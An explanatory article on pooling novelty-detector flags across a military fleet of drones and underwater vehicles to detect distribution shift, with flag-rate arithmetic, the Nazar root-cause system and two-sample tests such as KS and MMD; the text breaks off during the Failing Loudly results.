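# Pooling novelty flags from a military fleet to detect distribution shift

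## What a novelty flag is and what a fleet's flag rate measures

Armed forces put machine-learning models aboard drones, ships and underwater vehicles, mostly to find things in images, such as a truck under trees or a mine on the seabed. Such a model learns from a fixed set of examples, its training data, and good results on that data are weak evidence that it will do well on kinds of input the data lacked. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data a model now receives a distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time. One common precaution is a novelty detector, a small program that runs beside the model and marks any input that scores as unlike the training data. This yes-or-no mark is the novelty flag. Some systems also withhold their answer for such an input, and this abstention can be logged in the same records as a kind of flag.

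A crew may have good reason to dismiss a single flag, which concerns only one input, but a fleet produces thousands of flags. Its flag rate is the number of flagged inputs divided by the total number of inputs processed, for a stated set of units and period. The hope is that a rise in this rate would show that conditions across a whole theater have moved away from the training data, a shift that no single crew can see.

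### From the sensor to the log

An underwater vehicle hunting for mines can use side-scan sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A recognition model on board searches the picture and lists possible objects, each with a type and a confidence. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) report in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* that the performance of such models drops quickly away from easy terrain, because a strongly textured seabed and acoustic artefacts produce false detections and hide real objects. According to *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a different brand of sonar or a different operating frequency can also be enough to make real inputs differ from the training images.

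The vehicle might enter a bay thick with marine growth that the training images lacked. The detector computes a novelty score for each picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two ways to build the detector. A "filter" sits inside the recognition model and uses quantities the model already computes, so it needs little extra computing, but its quality depends on the model's. A "wrapper" is a second algorithm around the model, which makes its assessment more independent but requires more computing.

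The software then compares the score with a threshold, which engineers commonly set using familiar data. If they set it at the 98th percentile of the scores of familiar images, the detector will mistakenly flag 2% of familiar inputs. This percentage is the false-flag rate. The hit rate, the share of novel inputs that the detector flags, is much harder to fix in advance because it depends on which novelties turn up. Hodge and colleagues want the requirement to state both numbers from the start, as a specific false-positive rate at a specific true-positive rate, where it might otherwise ask for "a robust OOD detector" (OOD means out-of-distribution).

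A score above the threshold becomes a flag. The vehicle stores the result and, when it next has a link, sends it to a central table called the drift log.

### What the score measures

Most detectors score novelty in one of a few ways. A confidence score is based on the probability the model gives to the most likely of the classes it knows, and a low probability marks the input as suspect. A distance score measures how far the input's features, the numbers the model uses internally to represent it, are from those of the training examples. A reconstruction score needs a second network, trained to compress and rebuild the training images. The score is the size of the rebuilding error, which is larger for unfamiliar images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) adds generative methods, which create artificial novel examples to help separate familiar inputs from novel ones.

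None of these scores directly measures whether an input came from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize confidence and distance scores on these grounds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Low confidence means that the model is unsure which of its known labels applies, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous pictures. A large distance means that the input's features are unusual, but a model trained only to separate its own classes may never have learned the features that would distinguish a new object. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard distance detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.) Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

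Detecting dogs among cats is a deliberately hard test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports a more ordinary one for drones, in which classifiers trained on one collection of aerial scenes were given scenes from another. With a small network, six detectors that score one image at a time reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, with false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at a 95% true-positive rate. If novel images are the positives, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them would also flag more than four fifths of the familiar ones. The detectors were fast, taking roughly 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, not counting the classifier's own running time.

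The same experiment shows that a flag doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% on familiar scenes to 84% on new ones, so it still labeled most of the new images correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore separate monitors for inputs unlike the training data from monitors for inputs on which the model will fail, and add a third type for stated operating conditions such as weather. They call novelty at best a rough proxy for error, because models sometimes handle new inputs correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones. Operators use this proxy because they lack a better one. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is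 running.

### Three kinds of shift, and which of them a flag can register

*Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the data-checking software library DataEval, defines three kinds of shift according to which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) has changed, where x is an input and y is its correct label.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and correct labels, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, Alex Campbell, the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said in Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. The correct label for a mine is the same in both places, but the background is different. Novelty flags are best suited to detecting this kind of shift, provided the change affects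 the novelty score.

**Label shift** is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while each class keeps its appearance, P(x|y). A mine-hunting model might train on equal numbers of mines and harmless objects and then go to work where mines are rare. Every single input still resembles something in the training data, so the detector has nothing new to find. The flag rate can move all the same, and in an unhelpful direction. Say 5% of mine images and 1.5% of harmless ones draw false flags. An even mix gives a flag rate of 3.25%; a mix with 2% mines gives about 1.6%. The world has changed and the rate has fallen. (A type of mine wholly absent from the training data is a different matter. Li and colleagues class such cases as semantic shift, and a flag ought to catch them, subject to the trouble with the dogs.)

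**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given input, while P(x), the distribution of inputs, stays the same. DataEval's example is a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. If the variant looks the same to the sensor as the existing class, it gets the same novelty score and no flag. A better detector would not help because, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out, without labels one can detect only drifts that change the inputs, whether or not the correct answers also change. This gap matters to a military user because an enemy who disguises a new threat as a familiar harmless object is trying to cause this kind of drift.

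### The flag rate as a formula

Let π be the share of a fleet's inputs that are novel, α the false-flag rate and β the hit rate. Out of N inputs, πN are novel, and the detector flags a share β of them. The other (1 − π)N are familiar, and the detector flags a share α of those. Add the two groups of flags, divide by N, and the flag rate r is

r = (1 − π)α + πβ.

If the false-flag rate α is 2% and the detection rate β is 60%, the flag rate r is about 2.6% when 1% of inputs are novel and 4.9% when 5% are. A fivefold rise in novelty does not quite double the flag rate, because most of the flags at the start were false. The flag rate would also reach 4.9% if novelty stayed at 1% and the false-flag rate drifted up to about 4.3%.

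| Per 10,000 inputs | Novel inputs | Flags on novel inputs | Flags on familiar inputs | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (π = 1%, α = 2%) | 100 | 60 | 198 | 2.6% |
| More novelty (π = 5%, α = 2%) | 500 | 300 | 190 | 4.9% |
| More false flags (π = 1%, α = 4.34%) | 100 | 60 | 430 | 4.9% |

An analyst who sees only the last column can't tell the second row from the third, though one calls for examining the theater and the other for examining the detector. α can also rise without a fault, because it is an average over all the familiar inputs a fleet sees and goes up when more of them are ambiguous. A better hit rate could not raise r this much, because with novelty at 1% and every novel input flagged, r would reach only about 3%.

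If α and β are known, the formula can be solved to give π = (r − α)/(β − α). *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) gives this in general form for any yes-or-no classifier whose two rates differ. *Catching One in Five* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, and *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) credits Forman (2008) with showing that it can recover the true share reliably even when single verdicts are poor and positives are rare. A detector too weak to trust on one image may therefore still be useful for estimating the true share across a whole fleet.

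The difficulty is in knowing α and β. An analyst who believes that α is still 2% when it has risen to 4.3% will read a flag rate of 4.9% as 5% novel inputs, when the true figure is 1%. The hit rate β is harder to know, because engineers have to measure it on novelties they already have. Li and colleagues found that the features that best exposed one set of novel images made detection of other sets worse, so a β measured on last year's test set may be a poor guide to how well the detector will catch next year's novelties. The 60% in the example is also optimistic. On the usual bowed curve of hits against false flags, a detector with α = 2% and β = 60% has an AUROC of at least 0.79, higher than all six detectors that Almansour and Tonguz tried. With β = 20%, the same fivefold rise in novelty would lift the flag rate only from about 2.2% to 2.9%. *Catching One in Five* describes an automated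 checker that caught about a fifth of the faults it was meant to find, and concludes that a rate near zero from such a checker doesn't show how common the faults are.

The starting value of π may not be small either. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested models built on civilian images against pictures of military vehicles, because public military datasets are scarce. A fleet that fielded such a model would encounter many novel inputs from the first day, so its later flag rates would be best compared with its own early rate.

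### What a log entry must hold

A flag rate depends on how many inputs a unit processed as well as how many it flagged. Forty flags give a rate of 5% for a vehicle that processed 800 images, but 1% for one that processed 4,000. Each unit therefore has to report at least a count of its unflagged inputs too. Nazar, a monitoring system for phones, logs an entry after every run of the model, recording the detector's result, the device's identity and location, the time and the model version (Hao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Nazar*). A submarine drone with a low-bandwidth link could instead send only its total inputs and flags for each period.

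Those fields are a sensible minimum. A military log would also need the mission type, the sensor and its settings, and the detector's version and threshold, since changing any of these can change α. Keeping the raw score, or a coarse histogram of scores, lets analysts recompute old flags after a threshold changes. Abstentions need their own code. The log must also define what counts as one input, such as a video frame, a sonar picture or a single suspected object, and engineers must measure α and β on that same unit. *Catching One in Five* measured its detection rate per pattern of fault, but the correction needed a rate per turn of conversation, so its corrected figures are only illustrative.

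Collecting such records from many separate systems is hard even in civilian settings. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles that NIST, the US standards institute, identified in March 2026.

There appears to be no public account of an armed force that runs the whole scheme, in which units raise flags, the fleet pools them into a rate, and someone makes a decision based on that rate. The closest examples are two US Navy efforts. DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes monitoring after deployment and detection of data drift for Project AMMO, and FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports that the Data Edge Collection Kit gathers data aboard ships to retrain models. Neither account mentions counting flags across units. A secret program may exist, but without a public example, the case for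 pooling flags has to rest on civilian systems, laboratory tests and arithmetic. People who accept all of that evidence still disagree about what a fleet should monitor.

One view is that a fleet should detect distribution shift by counting novelty flags, because a count takes little bandwidth to send and errors in individual flags matter less when there are many flags. Another is that it should compare whole batches of inputs with the training data, because a change spread thinly over many inputs may push few of them past the threshold for a flag. Others would act only on answers that someone has checked and found wrong, because a fleet can answer correctly on many inputs that are new.

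## The case for counting flags across the fleet

Supporters of counting first argue that it takes few resources. A confidence detector only compares a score the recognition model already computes with a threshold, and nobody needs to check whether the model's answer was right. A vehicle's totals of inputs and flags fit in a few bytes, whereas a single sonar picture takes many thousands.

Labeling inputs by hand to check a model's answers is expensive. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) estimated that labeling half a percent of the roughly 500 million tweets then posted each day would cost $50,000 a day and require 350 workers on twelve-hour shifts. A fleet processes far fewer inputs than Twitter, but each one can be much harder to label, since confirming a mine on the seabed may take a second vehicle or a diver.

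The fullest worked example of this view is Nazar, a phone-monitoring system built by Hao and colleagues. They describe detection on any one input as "somewhat noisy" and expect that a loss of accuracy often has one specific cause that affects a large group of devices, so they use the pooled log to judge whether a shift has occurred.

### Why weak flags add up

Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs (the false-flag rate α) and 15% of novel ones (the hit rate β). This is a poor detector. Its AUROC could be as low as 0.55, about what Li and colleagues measured in their test with dogs. If a fifth of the fleet's inputs become novel, the flag rate rises from 5% to

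0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%.

Even then, only three in seven flags are for novel inputs, so a crew that dismisses a single flag is more often right than wrong.

Whether an analyst can see the rise depends on how much the rate varies by chance. The typical size of that variation for N independent inputs is the standard error, √(α(1 − α)/N). The table assumes that each vehicle processes 50 inputs.

| Inputs pooled | Flags expected at 5% | Flags expected at 7% | Standard error of the rate | Size of the rise |
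|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one vehicle) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 points | 0.6 standard errors |
| 1,000 (20 vehicles) | 50 | 70 | 0.69 points | 2.9 standard errors |
| 10,000 (200 vehicles) | 500 | 700 | 0.22 points | 9.2 standard errors |

The flags from one vehicle aren't enough to tell the new conditions from an unlucky day. Across 200 vehicles, the rise is about nine standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

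The same reasoning gives the number of inputs a fleet needs. Subtracting α from the flag-rate formula leaves a rise of π(β − α), where π is the novel share. For this rise to equal z standard errors, the fleet needs

N = z²α(1 − α) / [π(β − α)]².

Detecting a shift at three standard errors takes about 1,070 inputs if a fifth are novel and 17,100 if a twentieth are. A better detector with β = 60% would need only about 35 inputs in the first case. Pooling more inputs can therefore make up for a weak detector, but halving the gap between its flag rates on novel and familiar inputs quadruples the number needed.

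Pooling doesn't help if β is no higher than α, which can happen when a model is confidently wrong about new objects. The table's figures are also too optimistic for video, because 10,000 successive frames resemble each other and so hold much less information than 10,000 independent pictures. A new season or a different set of missions can also cause a clear rise in the flag rate, so the rate needs standardizing before anyone attributes the rise to a change in the theater.

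A single fleet-wide flag rate can also miss local shifts. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of monitoring, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) point out that failures often occur in small parts of the input space where global metrics don't show them. Suppose one bay supplies 200 of the 10,000 inputs and all 200 are novel. The fleet's flag rate then rises from 5% to 5.2%, less than one standard error. The bay's own flag rate is 15%, which for 200 inputs is about 6.5 standard errors above 5%. An analyst can find this only if the log records where each input came from.

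### Counting the inputs a classifier is unsure of

Some earlier drift detectors tracked the average uncertainty of a classifier's answers. Sethi and Kantardzic instead counted the inputs that fell within a fixed zone of uncertainty around the classifier's decision boundary, and called their share of all inputs the margin density. This is effectively a flag rate, though they computed it for a single data stream rather than a fleet.

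Their definition of the zone depends on the model. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, where x is the input and w and b are learned in training. The zone is the strip on either side of the boundary where |w·x + b| ≤ 1. Decision trees have no such strip, so for these they trained 20 trees, each on a random half of the input features. They counted an input as uncertain when the trees' averaged probabilities for the two classes differed by 0.5 or less.

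The monitoring then takes a few steps:

1. Cross-validation on the training data gives a reference margin density, MD_ref, and its standard deviation, σ_ref.
2. Each new input updates a moving average, MD_t = λMD_(t−1) + (1 − λ)S_t, where S_t is 1 if the input lies in the zone and 0 otherwise. With λ = (N − 1)/N and N = 500, each new input has a weight of 1/500.
3. The system suspects drift when |MD_t − MD_ref| > θσ_ref. Sethi and Kantardzic set θ to 2. A fall counts as well as a rise, because a shift can also empty the zone.
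4. Only then does the system ask for N correct labels. It retrains the model if accuracy on them is more than θ standard deviations below the reference accuracy.

The count is meant to change when a shift threatens accuracy and stay steady otherwise. To test this, researchers took six public datasets and, from the midpoint on, scrambled either the quarter of the features most useful to the classifier or the least useful quarter. Scrambling the most useful features cut accuracy sharply, in one dataset from 100% to about 68%, and the count raised an alarm in all six cases, with one false alarm. It raised none when they scrambled the least useful features. A rival detector that compared feature distributions without regard to the classifier raised 12 alarms over those six harmless changes.

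They also used four streams of real cybersecurity data, such as spam and phishing pages, in which drift occurs but nobody knows exactly when. The table gives unweighted averages and totals of their results for the support vector machine version of the count.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Alarms | False alarms | Inputs labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update the model | 72.8% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Check every answer | 91.6% | 5 | 0 | 100% |
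| Count uncertain inputs | 90.3% | 6 | 2 | 11% |
| Compare feature distributions | 88.3% | 12 | 7 | 19% |

Counting flags came within about a point of checking everything and used a ninth of the labels. Its advantage over comparing distributions was smaller on a larger set of forest-cover records, where counting raised 18 alarms and used labels for 24% of inputs, while comparing distributions raised 25 alarms and used labels for 34%.

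Another of their experiments bears on whether a fleet should log yes-or-no flags or average scores. They made artificial data in which any one of several features was enough to keep the classifier accurate, then shifted those features one after another. Average uncertainty changed as soon as the first feature shifted. The count of flags, which depends on a fixed cut-off, changed at the sixth, and the error rate changed at the seventh. The count therefore didn't respond to shifts that left the classifier accurate, but it still gave a little warning of the errors.

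The method can miss severe drift. When Sethi and Kantardzic shifted every feature at once, so that inputs landed far from the boundary but on the wrong side, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points and the margin density barely changed. They consider such drifts rare in practice and recommend a separate novelty detector for them. The risk may be more worrying for a military, since an opponent can choose the drift. The count also failed with a classifier that relied on very few features. On the phishing data, it raised no alarm, and accuracy was the same as with no monitoring.

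Labeling 11% of inputs might still be too much for a fleet, as it means 1,100 pictures in every 10,000. *Time to Retrain Detecting Concept Drifts in Machine Learning Systems* tested leading semi-supervised detectors, which use some labels, in an industrial setting. The detectors needed considerable labeling effort and worked only with certain types of model. The detector in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* sorts uncertainty scores into a histogram and applies a chi-square test, a standard check of whether counts in several bins have changed, so it keeps more information than a single cut-off does.

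### Nazar: from flags to a cause

Hao and colleagues at Columbia University released Nazar as a preprint in 2023 and published a later version in 2025 at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems. In the preprint, they considered eight detection techniques and dropped those that needed a second dataset, a second model or a backward pass through the network, which some compressed models can't perform. That left a threshold on the model's highest class probability and a statistical test on batches of these probabilities. The test did slightly better with batches of more than four images, but someone would have to decide how long a phone should wait for its batch to fill. They chose the threshold, and Nazar flags any image whose most likely class gets a probability below 0.9.

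They tried the detector on animal photographs, half of them clean and half altered in one of 16 ways, such as blur or fog. Its best F1 score was about 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered images that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) That is modest, because flagging every image would score 0.67 on an even mix. But pooling relies on the gap between the hit rate (β) and the false-flag rate (α). On an even mix F1 = 2β/(1 + α + β), so a score of 0.73 implies a gap of at least 26 percentage points, well above the ten in the example of weak flags.

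The central system can add details to the entries that phones send to the drift log, such as the weather at a phone's location. Each phone also uploads about 1% of its images, which are used later to adapt the model. Hao and colleagues explain the analysis with a log of five entries from two phones running an app that recognizes animals.

| Time | Phone | Weather | Place | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
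| 06:02:01 | 42 | Clear | Helsinki | No |
| 06:02:23 | 21 | Clear | New York | No |
| 06:04:55 | 21 | Clear | New York | Yes |
| 08:03:32 | 21 | Snow | New York | Yes |
| 11:05:01 | 42 | Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

Snow is the real cause here, and the flag at 06:04:55 is false. To find the cause, Nazar uses frequent itemset mining, a standard technique for finding attributes that often appear together. It starts with single attributes and builds up to combinations of at most three, and for each it computes four quantities. For snow these are:

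- **Occurrence**, the share of all entries with snow: 2/5, or 0.4.
- **Support**, the share of flagged entries with snow: 2/3, or 0.67.
- **Confidence**, the share of snow entries with a flag: 2/2, or 1.
- **Risk ratio**, the flagged share with snow divided by the flagged share without it: (2/2)/(1/3), or 3.

An attribute or combination becomes a candidate if it reaches 0.01, 0.01, 0.51 and 1.1 on these measures, respectively. Nazar ranks the candidates by risk ratio, and snow comes first. Snow in New York also qualifies, with a ratio of 2, as does New York alone, with a ratio of 1.3. Two of New York's three entries have flags, compared with one of Helsinki's two.

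These candidates overlap, so Nazar removes some of them in two further steps. In **set reduction**, it merges a narrow candidate into the highest-ranked broader one that contains it, so snow in New York is merged into snow. In **counterfactual analysis**, it checks whether the remaining candidates would still qualify if snow had caused no flags, by changing the flags on the snow entries to "no" and recalculating. New York then has one flag in three entries, a confidence of 0.33, so it no longer qualifies and only snow remains.

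Five entries are enough to illustrate the procedure but too few to establish a cause. If three flags fell on five entries at random, both snow entries would be flagged 30% of the time. Nazar's thresholds are shares and ratios that don't adjust for the number of entries, so a small log would also need a significance test.

The confidence threshold would cause more trouble for a fleet with weak flags. With the earlier detector, which flags 5% of familiar inputs and 15% of novel ones, a bay where every input is novel would have a risk ratio of 3, the same as snow in the toy log. But its confidence would be only 0.15, and Nazar's default settings would throw it out. A fleet would have to set this threshold relative to its own false-flag rate. No setting would help if a whole theater changed at once, because the risk ratio compares entries with one another and no place or type of weather would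 stand out. The plain flag rate over time would still show the change.

### How well Nazar found causes, and what adaptation gained

To test the search for causes, Hao and colleagues simulated two weeks of animal photographs and altered the images to match the weather. They evaluated the result with the Fowlkes–Mallows score, which is the square root of the product of two fractions. The first is the fraction of image pairs Nazar grouped under the same cause that really had the same cause. The second is the fraction of image pairs with the same cause that Nazar grouped together. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

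| True causes | Itemset mining alone | With set reduction | With counterfactual analysis too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | 0.919 | 0.919 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Fog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fog and snow | 0.891 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Fog and rain | 0.921 | 0.921 | 1 |
| Snow and rain | 0.926 | 0.934 | 1 |
| All three | 0.917 | 0.919 | 1 |

A detector with an F1 of only 0.73 on single images supported a nearly perfect grouping, which is strong evidence that individually unreliable flags are informative when pooled. Almost all of the improvement over plain mining came from the counterfactual step.

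Nazar uses the causes to adapt the model. Its default method, TENT, adjusts the model until it gives more confident answers on a batch of unlabeled images. TENT changes only the batch-normalization layers, which are small parts of the network that rescale its internal values. In ResNet50, these layers take up 0.4 megabytes, compared with 92 for the whole model, so a device could store several versions of them and receive them over a low-bandwidth link.

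In the main adaptation experiment, the unadapted model averaged 38.7% accuracy over clean images and 16 types of alteration. A single model adapted to all of them at once averaged 42.4%, and separate versions adapted to each cause averaged 61.5%. Hao and colleagues assumed here that Nazar had identified every cause correctly, so the 61.5% measures accuracy with correct causes, not with the causes Nazar would identify itself. The results also depended on the adaptation method. With another method, MEMO, adapting by cause gave only 42.3%, and adapting to everything at once gave 30.3%, which was worse than not adapting.

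Adapting a model to the wrong cause can greatly reduce its accuracy. A version adapted to fog was right on 66.7% of foggy images, but on only 16.4% of images with other alterations and 26.8% of clean ones. A version adapted to clean images was right on 74.6% of the clean ones.

Hao and colleagues also tried adapting only to the flagged images, but this always did worse than adapting to all the images. The result fits the case for counting, because single flags were too unreliable for choosing training images, while their pattern across the log was good enough to identify the weather.

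The whole system, with its real detector and its own search for causes, then ran on about 22,000 images made from photographs that cars had taken in European cities. Its average accuracy was 10.1% to 19.4% higher than that of adapting to everything, depending on the network. Removing set reduction and counterfactual analysis lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 9.7% and left the devices holding many more versions of the model. A full cycle averaged 49.5 minutes, including 46 seconds to find the causes. After adaptation, the detector flagged altered images about as often as clean ones. Nazar's designers intended this so that the same cause wouldn't repeatedly trigger the system, but it means that a fleet can't directly compare its flag rates before and after an update.

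### How far the Nazar results carry

In these experiments, software added synthetic rain, snow or fog to ordinary photographs on days when historical records reported that weather at the assigned place. Weather was also a field in the log, so the log always contained the true cause. The phones were simulated too, and the animal test had 16 in each of seven places, taking two pictures a day on average. Unlike a military fleet, they had no physical sensors that could get dirty and no commander who could move them all on the same morning.

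The log may not record the real cause of a shift. Hao and colleagues give the example of phones with distorting lenses from one manufacturer, where the log has no field for the lens manufacturer. Nazar might then group the phones by model or place and still produce a useful adaptation, but engineers would have to trace the problem to the lens themselves. On a naval fleet, the missing field might be the date of the last hull cleaning. Hao and colleagues suggest logging an exhaustive list of attributes. This makes the entries longer, which are easy for a phone to send but harder for a vehicle with an acoustic link, and each added field makes it more likely that some attribute will have a high ratio by chance.

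Results were weaker when the mix of classes was uneven. Hao and colleagues made some animals much more common than others in each place, and at the usual severity of weather Nazar no longer beat adapting to everything, because each version had learned from too narrow a range of images. Nazar led by 0.9% with four longer periods instead of eight. The uneven mix, a form of label shift, also raised the flag rate even though no new kind of animal had appeared.

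### Fleet and edge monitoring in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on "edge" devices, which run a model where the data are produced, often keeps an on-device check that takes little compute, but differs in what the device sends and what triggers retraining. In *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026), each device stores questionable inputs in a buffer, selecting them with a novelty detector or by comparing a driver's input with the model's output. The system raises an alarm when it detects drift and the buffer isn't empty, when the buffer is full, or when stored inputs have waited a long time without any drift. A full buffer gives the number of flags but not the total number of inputs, which is needed to calculate a flag rate.

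In *EdgeSync* (2025), edge devices such as road cameras send selected images and their model's answers to the cloud, where a larger model labels the same images. The cloud uses the agreement between the two models to estimate each device's recent accuracy and decide which model to retrain first. This estimate is closer than a novelty flag to what an operator wants to know, as long as the larger model can be trusted in the new conditions. But sending images takes more bandwidth than sending flags, so the method won't work for a vehicle that can send only a few numbers.

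In *DriftGuard* (2026), conditions change for different devices at different times, some suddenly and others over several steps. One of the methods it compares retrains every device when the fleet's average accuracy falls below a threshold. Staggered changes are hard to see in any average. Suppose ten vehicles in a hundred move into wholly novel water each week, with flag rates again 5% in familiar water and 15% in novel water. Each vehicle's flag rate jumps ten points when it moves, but the fleet's rises only one point a week. An analyst couldn't tell that slow climb from a change of season without per-vehicle counts, which show when each vehicle's rate jumped.

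In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2025) look for drift within subgroups that a person can describe, which is similar to Nazar's search for causes. Leest and colleagues think that the facts needed to explain a change often lie outside the model's own data. In their example, a website's records show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data pipeline would each explain the drop, but only the competitor's sale calls for retraining. Similarly, an operator who sees a rising flag rate can't tell whether to retrain until someone compares the drift log with the maintenance records and mission orders.

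Other designs address speed and false alarms. In *Responsive DNN Adaptation for Video Analytics against Environment Shift* (2025), mobile devices store specialist models for scenes they often encounter, which cut the delay in responding to a change by a factor of up to 35.5. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that needs no labels or onboard training data and is designed not to raise an alarm when a shift is harmless.

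A small public test on maritime drone pictures supports the premise that a model's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* runs an object detector trained on everyday scenes on 200 pictures that drones took over open water. For each possible object, the software computes an entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. The software then measures how far these values are from those for familiar pictures, in multiples of the distance between two familiar sets. The result was 3.43 for the drone pictures and 0.20 for a fresh set of familiar ones. Open water seen from above is a very large change for a model trained on street-level photographs. The test also compared all 5,613 entropy values from the drone pictures with the reference values at once, rather than counting flags.

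## The case for comparing whole batches of inputs

Supporters of batch testing think a fleet should routinely compare whole sets of novelty scores, as DataEval's test on drone pictures did, instead of counting flags. They argue that a threshold discards most of the information in a score, and that a population of inputs can change while each input still looks ordinary.

### What a threshold discards

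Suppose the novelty scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve and the detector flags the top 5%. The water then turns slightly murky, and every score rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The flag rate goes from 5% to about 7.4%, and an analyst who has only the flags needs about 730 inputs to detect that rise at three standard errors. An analyst who has the scores can compare their average with the familiar average, which takes only (3/0.2)² = 225 inputs. With the threshold at the median, the analyst with only flags would need about 360 inputs, but the detector would flag half of all familiar inputs, which would make the flags useless to a crew.

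A change in the mix of inputs may not affect the flag rate. Say a model is trained to recognize ten types of vehicle, using equal numbers of pictures of each, and the detector flags 2% of the pictures of each type. The enemy then withdraws nine types, so the fleet meets only trucks. The fleet can expect 20 flags per 1,000 pictures both before and after the change, because no single truck is novel. However, the number of pictures the model labels as trucks rises from about 100 to about 1,000. If all ten types were still equally common, five independent pictures would all show the same type only once in 10,000 tries (10 × (1/10)⁵), so a handful of pictures would reveal the change.

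The flag rate stays exactly flat here only because every vehicle type has the same false-flag rate. The change could still do harm. If the model is right on 90% of all vehicles but only 70% of trucks, its error rate triples from 10% to 30% when all the vehicles are trucks.

### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a fleet, the steps are:

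1. Engineers set aside a reference sample of familiar inputs.
2. Software collects a batch of new inputs, also called a window.
3. The software reduces every input in both sets to one or more numbers, such as a novelty score, the model's class probabilities or its internal features.
4. It computes a statistic that measures how much the two sets of numbers differ.
5. It converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. It reports a shift if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

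The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic** handles one number per input. Let F_p(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share for the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between them at any value of z:

Z = sup |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

In this invented example, the detector flags any score above 0.8.

| Score at or below | Reference | Batch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
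| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 0.6 | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

The flag rate is 2% in both sets, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, is 0.30. With a batch of 100 and a much larger reference sample, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 1.36/√100, or 0.14, so this difference is significant.

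If each input gives several numbers, the software can run a KS test on each of them. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten class probabilities and an overall significance level of 5%, the software reports a shift only if at least one test gives a p-value below 0.5%.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares all the numbers together. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives two inputs a similarity near 1 if their numbers are close and near 0 if they are far apart. A common choice is κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale of what counts as close. For reference inputs x and batch inputs y,

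MMD² = mean κ(x, x′) + mean κ(y, y′) − 2 × mean κ(x, y),

where each mean covers pairs of different inputs. If the batch resembles the reference, pairs across the two sets are as similar as pairs within each set, and the result is close to zero. With mean similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 within the sets and 0.5 across them, it is 0.3. To get a p-value, the software pools the inputs, shuffles them into two new sets many times, and finds how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large.

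MMD can detect changes that testing each channel separately would miss. DataEval gives the example of a sensor whose noise used to be independent in each channel but is now correlated across them. Each channel still looks normal when tested alone. MMD takes more computing time because it compares inputs in pairs, and 1,000 inputs form about half a million pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million.

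### How many images a test needs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early trial of these tests on images. They used two public collections with ten classes each, one of handwritten digits and one of small color photographs, and altered the test images in various ways. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, then recorded how often each test found a shift at the 5% level.

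KS tests on the classifier's ten probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction, did best overall. On average, they detected 19% of the simulated shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The results depended heavily on the type of shift.

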